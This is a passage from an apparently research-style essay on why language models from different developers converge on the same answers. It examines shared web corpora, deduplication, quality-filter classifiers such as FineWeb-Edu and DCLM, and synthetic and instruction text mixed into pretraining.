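They also compared five Llama models from Meta with the seven unrelated models, using ten objects. The average distance was 0.441 for the Llamas and 0.445 for the unrelated models, a difference that could be due to chance. On this test, choosing models from different developers added almost no variety. The models date from 2024, and seven is a small sample. Some of the people may have secretly used chatbots, but that would have made their answers more alike and narrowed the gap between people and models.

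### What needs a cause

Given the criticism of *Artificial Hivemind*, a cosine similarity of 0.8 is not evidence that two models' answers express the same idea. The criticism does not affect the exact matches in Parikh's experiment or the count of river metaphors. Those results show that the most frequent answer is often the same for models from different developers, though they agree far more on some prompts than on others.

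If 31% of people say "oak" first, two people chosen at random both say it about 10% of the time. Two models that had learned exactly these human responses would also both say it about 10% of the time, but the real models do so at least 90% of the time. A shared source that merely reflected what people say would explain why models have the same favourite, but not why they choose it so often. Either "oak" has a much larger lead in the text that models learn from than it had among the students, or something in training or in the way companies run the models increases its lead.

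## What the developers' web corpora have in common

If web text is the reason models from different companies favour "oak", the companies must train on similar text. They rarely publish their corpora, so the best descriptions come from open projects. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face built FineWeb, a public English corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

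### From web pages to a corpus

FineWeb starts from Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007. Each snapshot contains the pages' HTML, including menus and boilerplate. Penedo and colleagues took 96 snapshots and extracted the main text with the program trafilatura. They removed pages from blocklisted adult sites, kept pages that a language classifier scored at least 0.65 for English, and then removed those that were repetitive or seemed low-quality, which left about 36 trillion tokens.

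Next came deduplication, because the web is full of mirrors and copied pages. FineWeb uses MinHash, which estimates how many five-word sequences two documents share. A hash function turns each sequence into a number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. Let s be the number of sequences that two documents share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. Their smallest numbers then match with probability s. Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and counted two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. The probability of that is

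1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is about 77% when s = 0.75 and 5% when s = 0.5.

This method removes only documents that are similar as a whole, so a joke that appears on a thousand otherwise different pages stays in the corpus a thousand times. The older corpus C4 removes repeated three-line passages, and CC-100 removes repeated paragraphs, so either could remove copies of a joke that is in its own paragraph. Two corpora made from the same pages can therefore contain different numbers of copies of the same joke.

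The weights also depend on whether developers remove duplicates across snapshots. When Penedo and colleagues did so, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and a model trained on them was little better than one trained without deduplication. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and produced a better model, so they used that method for FineWeb. A page that stayed online for years can therefore appear in FineWeb dozens of times.

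Other public corpora go through similar steps with different tools, as Penedo and colleagues and *GneissWeb* (2025) describe:

| Corpus | Tool for extracting text | What deduplication removes |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl part of the Pile | jusText | Near-duplicate documents |
| RefinedWeb | trafilatura | Near-duplicate documents and exact repeated passages |
| FineWeb | trafilatura | Near-duplicate documents within a snapshot |
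| DCLM-Baseline | resiliparse | Near-duplicate documents |

Developers also reuse one another's filtering rules. FineWeb's first quality filters came from MassiveText, the corpus used to train Gopher, and some later ones came from C4. DCLM-Baseline reuses RefinedWeb's filters. Some developers then use a classifier to keep only the highest-rated documents, which could make the corpora even more alike.

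In the last step, developers mix web text with books, Wikipedia, research papers and code, or combine several web corpora. Hugging Face chose a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational text from FineWeb, and 40% DCLM for the English web text of its small model SmolLM2, according to *SmolLM2* (2025). Both corpora come from Common Crawl, so a mixture of corpora may still have a single source.

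### How much the corpora overlap

Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, measured how much public corpora overlap in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. They pooled at least five corpora for each language, grouped near-duplicate documents, and recorded which corpora each group came from. They report that over 40% of the tokens in the Arabic corpora are duplicates between corpora. That figure matches the share that deduplication removed from the pool, so it may include some repeats within a single corpus.

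After deduplication, the Arabic pool held 177.8 billion tokens, of which 54.1 billion, or 30%, came from documents found in at least two corpora. The share was 33% for Turkish and 36% for Hindi. Repeats within a single corpus can't inflate these figures, because they were removed before the tokens were counted.

Some of this overlap exists because one corpus contains another. CulturaX was built partly from mC4, the multilingual version of C4, so some overlap between CulturaX and C4 is expected. The percentage also depends on which corpus is used as the base. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that 58% of C4's Tamil text also appears in CulturaX, but only 7% of CulturaX's Tamil text appears in C4.

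A corpus from less familiar parts of the web can overlap very little with other corpora. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a crawl of German academic websites in which only 5% of the web pages and 9% of the PDF documents had a possible match in any of three other German corpora.

None of these percentages covers English, the main language of the agreement experiments, or any commercial chatbot. Penedo and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own web crawls and the corpora behind Llama 3 and Mixtral were unpublished. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) treats Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo as drawing on overlapping text from Common Crawl, GitHub, books and Wikipedia, and calls complete independence unattainable at this scale. That is very likely right, but only OLMo's developers publish enough for anyone to measure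 the overlap.

Overlap in documents may not matter much, because different samples of the same kind of text can have nearly the same effect on a model. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, drew five random subsets of 8.5 billion tokens from each of three web corpora and trained a small model on each subset. Subsets of the same corpus had nearly the same word frequencies, and the models trained on them had similar scores on multiple-choice tests. A company that runs its own crawler could likewise collect different pages from other developers and still train a similar model.

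### From similar corpora to similar answers

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the statistics of its corpus. Take some context c, meaning the text so far. Let p(w | c) be how often token w comes next in the corpus, as a share of all the times c occurs, and let q(w | c) be the probability that the model gives it. The model's average loss in that context is

−Σ p(w | c) log q(w | c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

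The entropy H(p) depends only on the corpus. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the corpus's probabilities p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. A model with enough capacity and training would therefore reproduce the corpus's conditional probabilities, and two such models would agree to the extent that their corpora do.

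Shared text limits how different those probabilities can be. Suppose that in each of two corpora, a fraction λ of the occurrences of c comes from text that both contain. Let S be the next-token distribution in the shared text, and let R_A and R_B be the distributions in the rest. Then

p_A − p_B = [λS + (1 − λ)R_A] − [λS + (1 − λ)R_B] = (1 − λ)(R_A − R_B)

If two corpora share a fraction λ of their text, the probability of any set of next tokens can differ between them by at most 1 − λ. Here λ is the overlap in contexts that resemble the prompt, which could be far from the overlap of the corpora as a whole. If λ is 0.4, the limit is 0.6, so the most likely next tokens can still be quite different. Whether the models agree then depends mostly on how similar the unshared text is.

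This argument is exact only for contexts that occur many times in the corpus. Most chatbot prompts never occurred there word for word, so the model has to generalise from similar passages, and the formula doesn't determine how it does so.

Still, models that share a corpus have similar outputs. *TokenPrint* (2026) scores the similarity of output probabilities between pretrained models. GPT-NeoX and Pythia, which the same organisation trained on the Pile in separate projects, score 0.43. Cerebras-GPT, which another organisation trained on the Pile with a different tokenizer and training recipe, scores 0.35. Qwen2.5-7B, a comparison model from outside this group, scores only 0.05 to 0.10 against various Pythia checkpoints.

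Qwen's low score is a reason not to assume that any two web corpora produce nearly the same model. However, the score measures excess similarity, so it may leave out much of what all language models have in common, which is what matters here.

Kim and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of the corpus itself by training models from scratch on C4, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and OpenWebText, with the same recipe at each model size. They trained their largest models on the first three corpora, and none of the three was best on every test. C4 gave the highest scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, while FineWeb-Edu did best on science questions. On all eight tests they plot for these models, accuracy was higher when the corpus's word frequencies were closer to the test's.

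All four corpora contained nearly all the words in the tests, but in different proportions. The same is presumably true of tree names. Every large web corpus mentions maples, but models trained on different corpora may learn to give them different probabilities. Kim and colleagues measured correct answers to multiple-choice questions, however, and those scores don't show whether the models would name the same tree.

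### Do models repeat the most common words?

The simplest version of the pretraining account is that models name whichever word is most common on the web. This held in only 14 of Parikh's 96 categories. For each category, he used several bodies of text to compare the frequencies of all the different answers that any model gave.

"Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot", but when asked for a vegetable, the models answered "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" only 4 times out of 828. Among the 122 words that models gave when told to pick any word, "serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency.

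Parikh also calculated that if a program drew its answers in proportion to word frequency, the models' top answer would get an average share of 12%. Its actual share was 63%. Sharpening the word frequencies can't close this gap, because it would only widen the lead of "potato" over "carrot".

Word frequency has some influence. Within a category, more common words tended to get more answers. The rank correlation averaged 0.30 and was positive in 82 of 95 categories. But the top answer's lead was no larger when it was a common word than when it was a rare one.

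Including a word's other meanings in a raw count can help or hurt the frequency explanation, though Parikh argues that it is part of what makes the test generous to that explanation. The verb "rose" adds to the count for the flower, which helps the explanation, but the verb "saw" adds to the count for the tool and could push it above "hammer". Some of the 82 failures may come from such words, and a count restricted to the right meaning would be fairer. The explanation would still fail for "carrot" and "serendipity", because the words that outrank them don't do so because of a second meaning.

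Defenders of the pretraining account can reply that models learn which words follow which contexts, not bare word counts. By Bayes' rule,

P(word | context) ∝ P(word) × P(context | word)

so "carrot" can beat "potato" if a larger share of its mentions occur where someone is giving an example of a vegetable. The jump in Parikh's results for "diamond" when the prompt changed from "gemstone" to "precious stone" shows such an effect of context, since the word is equally common whatever the prompt.

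The reply still has to account for the size of the lead. "Carrot" was the answer about 190 times as often as "potato", despite being a third as common. If the models reproduced the conditional probabilities in their corpora, a mention of "carrot" would have to be almost 600 times as likely as a mention of "potato" to occur in the right kind of context. If post-training sharpened the answers as much as a temperature of 0.25 would, the lead before post-training would need to be only about 3.7 to 1 (the fourth root of 190), and a mention of "carrot" would have to be only about 11 times as likely to occur in that context. A ratio of 11 is much easier to believe than one of almost 600, which is some evidence for the amplification account.

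But the conditional explanation is too easy to defend if anyone can choose the context after seeing the answer. A fair test would fix the contexts in advance, such as "vegetables such as …" and quiz questions that ask for a vegetable, and count the answers in a published corpus. If the explanation is right, the models' top answer should be the most common one in far more than 14 of the 96 categories. Researchers should compare the counts with the answers of a model trained on that same corpus, since other corpora may differ.

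Such counts are hard to get right because most long contexts are too rare for reliable estimates, and the results depend on how researchers fill the gaps. Kim and colleagues used plain word frequencies in their study for this reason. A base model can avoid this problem because its probabilities already combine evidence from many similar contexts. Parikh found that base models ranked the common answer first among about six candidates in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. This result is consistent with the reply, although a base model may also have learned from assistant-style text during mid-training.

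An experiment could separate the effect of word counts from the effect of context. Researchers would replace "oak" with "maple" in half of the passages that give an example of a tree, and make the opposite replacement in other passages so that each word stays as common as before. They would then train one model on the original corpus and one on the edited corpus. If the two models give different answers when asked for a favourite tree, the contexts must be the cause, because the word counts are the same.

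### Agreement across borders and developers

Researchers without access to the corpora can compare how much different pairs of models agree. If shared data causes the agreement, pairs that share more data should agree more.

In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared how 18 models from 11 companies in three countries ranked the numbered sentences in each of 120 web documents by importance. For each pair of models, they counted the sentences that both models ranked in the top fifth, which is 14 sentences in a document of median length. They subtracted the number expected from the sentences' positions and lengths alone, then divided the result by the total number of sentences in the top fifth.

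The median score was 0.093 for pairs of models and 0.040 for pairs of people who had highlighted the same documents for their own purposes. Pairs of models from the same country scored 0.090, and pairs from different countries scored 0.095. Nakayashiki and Watanabe remark that if shared corpora or national style explained the similarity, pairs from the same country should have scored higher.

The difference amounts to only 0.07 of a sentence in a document of median length, and the study reports no margin of error for it. A developer's nationality is also a poor guide to its training data, since companies in any country can download Common Crawl. If they all do, the pretraining account predicts that models will agree about as much across borders as within them, which is what the study found.

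Model size may also have affected the comparison. Two small models scored 0.041, while two of the most capable scored 0.164. Several of the small models, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite, are American, which probably lowers the average for pairs from the same country.

All 18 models were tuned to follow instructions, so the study can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. The models also chose among sentences they were given, which is quite different from coming up with a joke or naming a tree.

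*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) compared how 67 open models internally process 850 documents from the Pile. In most language models, components called attention heads determine how much each earlier token affects the processing of later ones. For each model, the researchers added up the attention that each token received, weighted by the size of its effect. They then measured how similarly two models ranked the parts of each document, after removing the effect of position.

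| Pair of models | Number of pairs | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its instruction-tuned version | 12 | 0.968 |
| Same family, different sizes | 22 | 0.889 |
| Same model and data, different random seed | 225 | 0.821 |
| Same architecture, different developers | 28 | 0.788 |
| Different developers and data | 85 | 0.755 |

The correlation between two models was close to zero when they processed different documents, so their agreement depends on the text. During the training of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, its agreement with four models from other families stayed near zero until it predicted text better than a table of token pairs, then rose to 0.84. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that the models have more in common than simple token counts.

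The correlation is 0.755 between models from different developers trained on different data, slightly below the 0.821 between models that differ only in random seed. The gap would probably be wider if the re-seeded models were larger. They are all small Pythia models, some with only 14 million parameters, and the smallest agree least. Re-seeded pairs with 410 million parameters averaged 0.900. The researchers also scored the re-seeded models on longer stretches of text, so the two groups aren't directly comparable.

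Post-training barely changed the result in the first row (0.968), but the models were processing passages from the Pile, not answering questions. Post-training could leave attention to such passages almost unchanged and still transform the reply to "tell me a joke", so the 0.968 doesn't necessarily support the pretraining account. Maiorca and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, models with similar predictions respond similarly to changes in their input, and they find that attention roughly tracks those responses. They don't prove the reverse, so similar attention need not mean similar answers. The 67 models also include both base and tuned models, and those with "different data" may still share a lot of web text.

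A better test needs models whose corpora are known to differ. Nakayashiki and Watanabe planned to include OLMo-3 because its corpus is public, but no provider offered the model. Including it would not have settled the question, because OLMo also draws on Common Crawl and the other models' corpora are secret.

*Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large collection of openly licensed text that includes much more than web crawls. A comparison with FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains found an overlap of less than 2% of pages and 1% of domain names. Researchers could train one model on each corpus, give both the same post-training, and compare their answers.

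If two models both answer "Everest" when asked to name a mountain, that would prove little about shared pretraining data, since two corpora with no pages in common still describe the same world. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* leaves open how to separate the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure. Prompts for which the two corpora favour different answers would be more useful.

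## Quality classifiers that choose pretraining documents

Two developers who crawl different pages can still train on similar text if they use the same standard to decide which pages to keep. Many developers use a classifier, a small program that scores every page. According to Penedo and colleagues, the classifier used to filter GPT-3's corpus learned from WebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to), Wikipedia and books. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that the developers of the LLaMA, GPT and PaLM models all used quality classifiers.

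Newer classifiers learn from ratings or text that tuned models produce, so one model's post-training can affect which web pages the next model learns from.

### FineWeb-Edu

Penedo and colleagues selected FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, in four steps:

1. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a tuned model from Meta, scored 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers.
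2. The researchers trained a much smaller model to predict those scores. An existing embedding model turned each page into a vector, and a linear regression turned the vector into a score. They used 410,000 of the rated pages for training and the other 50,000 for checking.
3. The small model scored all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of GPU time.
4. The researchers rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept the pages that got at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%.

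The small model's decisions matched Llama's fairly well, with an F1 score of 82% on the 50,000 pages held back for checking. This score falls when the small model keeps pages that Llama would drop or drops pages that Llama would keep.

The filter left FineWeb-Edu with a larger share of pages about education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia and academic text better than a model trained on FineWeb, but was generally worse at predicting Reddit posts and ordinary web pages. It also did better on exams, scoring 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 46% for the FineWeb model.

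Most of the web's jokes are presumably on entertainment pages, so FineWeb-Edu may contain fewer jokes. But a science teacher's page might well include a joke about atoms. Nobody seems to have checked which jokes pass the filter.

### The DCLM classifier

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) filtered web documents for the DCLM-Baseline dataset with fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and word pairs. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, used as bad examples. The good examples were synthetic requests and answers from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection for training assistants, and popular answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. They kept the 10% of web documents that scored highest.

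The classifier learned to recognise text that resembles an assistant's answer or a good forum explanation. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) repeats this training and finds that many well-formed, informative texts score zero. It suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat news articles, and other text that isn't in question-and-answer form, as low quality.

Li and colleagues chose these examples because they led to higher test scores. On a set of 22 tests, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 when its training data was selected with this filter and 35.7 with a filter that used Wikipedia as the good examples. Other developers run many of the same tests, so they have a reason to adopt the same filters even without consulting one another.

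*GneissWeb* reuses the DCLM classifier and adds a second one trained on synthetic text and pages that a language model rated as educational. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a paper on a family of small models, lists OpenHermes 2.5 and Explain Like I'm Five among its good examples, like DCLM. Penedo and colleagues report that the corpora of Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 were filtered with classifiers for educational content, which were developed using synthetic data.

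### When filtering makes corpora more alike

Whether a shared filter increases the overlap between two corpora depends on what the developers collected. Suppose the web has 1,000 pages, and a classifier would keep 100. Overlap here means the number of pages that both developers have, divided by the number that at least one has.

| What the two developers do | Overlap before filtering | Overlap after filtering |
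|---|---|---|
| Each crawls a random half of the web; same classifier | 33% | 33% |
| Each crawls half, but both favour the pages the classifier would keep; same classifier | 35% | 67% |
| Both use all 1,000 pages; same classifier | 100% | 100% |
| Both use all 1,000 pages; unrelated classifiers that keep 100 pages each | 100% | 5% |

In the first row, each developer has 500 pages, and they share about 250 of the 750 distinct pages. The filter leaves each with about 50 pages, and they share about 25 of the remaining 75. It removes shared and unshared pages at the same rate, so the overlap stays at about one third.

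In the second row, each developer collects 80 of the 100 pages that the classifier would keep, perhaps because those pages are on well-known sites, and 420 of the 900 that it would reject. The two developers share about 64 of the pages it would keep and 196 of those it would reject, which is 260 of the 740 pages that at least one of them collected. After filtering, they share 64 of the remaining 96.

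A shared filter can also make corpora more alike without increasing the number of shared pages. If explanatory text makes up a tenth of one developer's crawl and half of another's, a filter that keeps only explanatory text removes that difference. In terms of the earlier formula for corpora that share a fraction λ of their text, the filter makes the unshared parts more similar.

This affects answers by changing how often each one appears. If a filter keeps some share of the passages that give "carrot" as an example of a vegetable, and another share of those that give "potato", then

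new odds of "carrot" over "potato" = old odds × (share of "carrot" passages kept) / (share of "potato" passages kept)

Suppose the shares are 12% and 6%, perhaps because pages for schoolchildren mention carrots more often. The odds of "carrot" then double. If post-training sharpens the model's answers as much as a temperature of 0.25 would, it raises the odds to the fourth power, turning the doubling into a sixteenfold increase. A modest bias in the filter could have a large effect on the final answers. These percentages are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones by running the public classifiers on a sample of pages.

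Agreement that comes from a filtered corpus originates in pretraining, even if the preference behind it came from an older model's post-training. A filter can pass on only some of that preference. Llama rated whole pages for their value to schoolchildren, so its ratings did not directly record preferences such as which vegetable it would name. The DCLM classifier can pass on preferences more directly because it learned from the wording of synthetic answers and may favour pages that share their vocabulary.

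### How far two classifiers agree

Real classifiers give results close to the last row of the example. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, applied the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to the same Common Crawl snapshot. The two classifiers selected 11.4 million documents between them. Both chose 10.1% of these, FineWeb-Edu's alone chose 35.4%, and DCLM's alone chose 54.4%.

Su and colleagues also listed the 1,000 domains that supplied the most documents to each of the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM selections, and only 368 were on both lists. FineWeb-Edu's top 20 included Britannica, Wikipedia and NASA, while DCLM's included LiveJournal, IMDb and a fan fiction site.

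An overlap of 10.1% is still about twice what two unrelated classifiers would produce. Across 13 snapshots, the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated 8% of the text as high quality and the DCLM classifier rated 11%, and two independent selections of those sizes would overlap by about 5%. The comparison is rough because the 8% and 11% are shares of tokens, not documents. The classifiers seem to select for some of the same qualities, but developers who filter the same crawl with different classifiers end up with fewer pages in common than if neither had filtered.

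Many developers use more than one classifier. For Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues combined DCLM's classifier with two new ones trained on ratings by tuned models from Mistral and Nvidia. Each document received the highest of its three scores, so it needed a high score from only one classifier. This raised the share of text rated as high quality to 25%. But the two new classifiers used the same 460,000 pages and the same embedding model as FineWeb-Edu's, so they are less independent than their different rating models suggest.

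Mixing selections has a similar effect. *SmolLM2* reports that mixing FineWeb-Edu and DCLM combined their strengths. Small trial models scored higher on school-style exams when trained on FineWeb-Edu, and higher on two tests of common sense when trained on DCLM. A mix is broader than either dataset alone, but it overlaps with the corpus of every developer who uses either one.

Similar filters can also produce different corpora when the web text they filter differs. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) finds that filtered Romanian text contains less about science and more about food and business than filtered English text.

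### Style and educational value

If classifiers reward a style of writing, they could make corpora sound alike even when the pages cover different subjects. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether classifiers reward style, using 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. They had a tuned model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite each page in Wikipedia's style while keeping its information. Then they scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two new Nemotron-CC classifiers.

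| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Rewritten pages that newly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, Mistral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, Nvidia ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column shows the share of rewritten pages that reached the threshold of 3 after their originals scored 2 or less. The paper's abstract reports about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but its detailed results show 6%. Either figure is large for a filter that keeps only about 9% of its text.

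A language model rewrote every page in Wikipedia's style, so the scores may have risen because of that style, the absence of clutter, or the way tuned models write. The study doesn't separate these explanations, but a comparison with pages rewritten by people, or by the same model in another style, would help to do so.

The classifiers' generous scores seem to come partly from the ratings they were trained on. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students rate 100 documents using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, and the students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a later Llama model. The documents were chosen because their scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap could be smaller on ordinary pages. The gap also doesn't prove that Llama's ratings are worse for choosing training data, since Li and colleagues found that human judgements were of limited use for identifying good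 training text.

### Does filtering reduce diversity?

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* that quality filters cause "diversity collapse" by favouring text that resembles a narrow set of good examples. Their alternative turns each document into a vector and repeatedly picks documents whose vectors point in directions that those already selected hardly cover.

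Researchers trained models on web text chosen in different ways. Each model had the same architecture, 1.1 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens of training text. Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| How the web text was chosen | Bits per byte on program code | Average accuracy on seven language tests |
|---|---|---|
| For diversity, 40% kept | 2.56 | 48.9% |
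| By the DCLM classifier, 40% kept | 2.67 | 50.2% |
| At random | 2.73 | 47.7% |

The model trained on the DCLM classifier's selection predicted code better than the model trained on random pages, but selecting for diversity helped more. Ma and colleagues conclude from the first column that the classifier discards too much text related to code. The results don't show that quality filtering was worse than leaving the crawl unfiltered. DCLM-Baseline keeps only 10% of documents, however, and a stricter filter could lose more.

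Filtering can make a corpus less varied without making a model's answers less varied. For example, a filter could remove every page about celebrity gossip without changing which tree a model names first when asked to name trees.

Large developers may also have reasons to filter less strictly. Su and colleagues estimate that without near-duplicates, FineWeb-Edu shrinks from 1.3 trillion tokens to 0.2 trillion, so training on many trillions of tokens would repeat the same text many times. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl reach a lower loss than those trained on filtered versions if both the model and the training run are large enough. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) similarly recommends using filters to remove bad text rather than to select a tiny excellent subset.

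*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports the opposite for German, where repeated training on a small, strictly filtered set beat a single pass over a larger one. There is much less text to choose from in German than in English, which may explain the difference. If the largest English models use looser filters, classifiers probably account for less of the agreement between their answers.

### How to test the effect on agreement

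No known study has trained models that differ only in whether their data was quality-filtered and then compared how often different models give the same answers. Several groups have trained suitable models, but they report test scores or loss. Su and colleagues, for example, trained models with 8 billion parameters on documents chosen by different classifiers. The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM models had similar average scores, 59.0 and 58.4, but the researchers did not compare their answers to open questions.

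A proper experiment would start with two pools of web pages that favour different answers, such as pages from two separate groups of websites. Two random samples of the same crawl wouldn't be enough, because models trained on them would probably agree already. From each pool, researchers would select three corpora of equal size: one at random, one with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and one with DCLM's. They would train a model on each corpus with the same recipe, then repeat the training with other random seeds. They would give every base model the same few example questions and answers, sample many answers to prompts such as "Name a tree", and compare the answers of models trained on different pools.

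If a shared classifier makes models converge, the two FineWeb-Edu models should agree more than the two models trained on random pages. Normalized overlap should rise as well. If it doesn't, the filter may only have made each model more repetitive. A FineWeb-Edu model and a DCLM model might also agree more than the random pair, which would mean that filtering can bring models closer even when developers use different classifiers. To test whether a tuned model's judgement matters, researchers could add a classifier trained on human ratings of the same pages.

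Penedo and colleagues released the models from their comparisons, so researchers could start with an easier test: checking whether the model trained on FineWeb-Edu gives "oak" and "carrot" a higher probability than the one trained on FineWeb. Comparing one pair of models can't measure convergence between developers, but it would show whether this filter moves a model towards the answers that chatbots give.

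## Instruction data and synthetic text inside base models

Companies usually train base models on instructions, worked answers and text generated by other models, as well as web pages. If a base model already tends to answer "oak", that tendency may come from the added text rather than from what people wrote on the web.

### What developers add before post-training

The Allen Institute for AI trained the OLMo 3 base model on 6 trillion tokens and then on a selected mid-training mix of 100 billion (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026). *Olmo 3* (2025), the institute's paper, lists the contents of that mix, at least 14% of which is instructions or reasoning, meaning the step-by-step working that some models write before they answer.

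| Text in OLMo 3's mid-training mix | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Flan, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions | 5.0 billion |
| SFT data from Tülu 3 | 1.1 billion |
| Reasoning by Alibaba's QwQ | 1.9 billion |
| Reasoning from Nvidia's Llama Nemotron data | 1.3 billion |
| Reasoning from the OpenThoughts2 collection | 1.3 billion |
| Reasoning by Google's Gemini | 0.2 billion |
| Other synthetic reasoning | 3.3 billion |

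The developers label all of this as synthetic, but Flan consists mostly of older datasets for tasks such as translation and question answering, rewritten as instructions. Its examples are formatted like chatbot exchanges but don't necessarily reflect a chatbot's preferences.

OLMo 3's base model was trained on about 1.45 million documents from Tülu 3's SFT data, so the two families are not independent. This matters for the evidence from Fortier and colleagues and from Parikh, who both follow Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 through post-training as separate families.

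OLMo 3 also uses QwQ text in both base training and post-training. Its Think version starts post-training with about 2.3 million reasoning examples from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Comparing the base model with Think therefore measures the effect of giving more QwQ text to a model already trained on some.

The institute's previous model, OLMo 2, had a similar recipe. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding a specialised mix during annealing improved the model's scores on many tests. The pool for that mix contains 17 billion tokens of Flan, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). That is roughly ten times the size of all the post-training data for the largest OLMo 2 model, which *OLMoTrace* (2025) puts at 1.6 billion tokens.

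*Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) describes a model that Tencent pretrained on 16 trillion tokens and then annealed on 300 billion, while quickly lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model. The annealing mix contained code, mathematics and synthetic text, and Tencent deliberately added a substantial part of the instruction data it would otherwise have used in SFT. The model then needed less SFT. Tencent also included some web text, partly to stop the base model from writing test-like questions when it should continue an ordinary passage.

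Microsoft's Phi models contain far more synthetic text. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, explain that the Phi-3 models trained first on mostly filtered web text and then, in a second phase, on mostly synthetic text. For Phi-4, Microsoft used one mix throughout pretraining:

| Source | Share of Phi-4's pretraining | Times the model saw each text, on average |
|---|---|---|
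| Synthetic text | 40% | 13.8 |
| Web pages rewritten by a model | 15% | 5.2 |
| Ordinary web pages | 15% | 1.2 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 2.4 |
| Books, research papers and similar sources | 10% | 1.7 |

Abdin and colleagues argue that if a fact appears only on web forums, a model will assign it a low probability in a chat, because chats and forums differ so much in style. Rewriting the fact in a chatbot's style raises that probability. They are therefore deliberately changing which text is likely to follow a request, and the pretraining account relies on that conditional probability to explain "carrot".

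Their method could also favour common answers. Many of the questions they collected from websites had no reliable solution, so they had models write several answers to each and chose among them by majority vote. Voting should improve accuracy in mathematics, but on a question with many good answers it would select the most common one and discard the others.

### Model-written text in the crawl

A developer who adds no synthetic text will still collect some, because people publish it on the web. The clearest documented case involves decoy pages rather than chatbot prose, generated by Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in an endless maze of pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that Common Crawl captured 53 pages from one such maze in 2025. Two of the crawls held 36 of those pages, and a search of the FineWeb documents from both crawls found one. That fits the paper's reconstruction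 of FineWeb's filters, which let through 3% of the captured maze pages.

The low rate for decoy pages may not hold for chatbot prose, because chatbots write the kind of fluent explanation that quality filters tend to favour. The paper on decoys also found that the filters behind StarCoder2, a programming model, kept 93.6% of the code from a tool called Poison Fountain, even though much of it was defective.

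### Newer base models and benchmark tasks

Researchers can also look for signs of instruction data in a base model's behavior. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) does this for 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It uses MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems.

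They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports from late that year onwards begin to mention practices that could prepare a model for such tests. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo put instruction data into pretraining, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The researchers then fitted this equation:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

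C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. That advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

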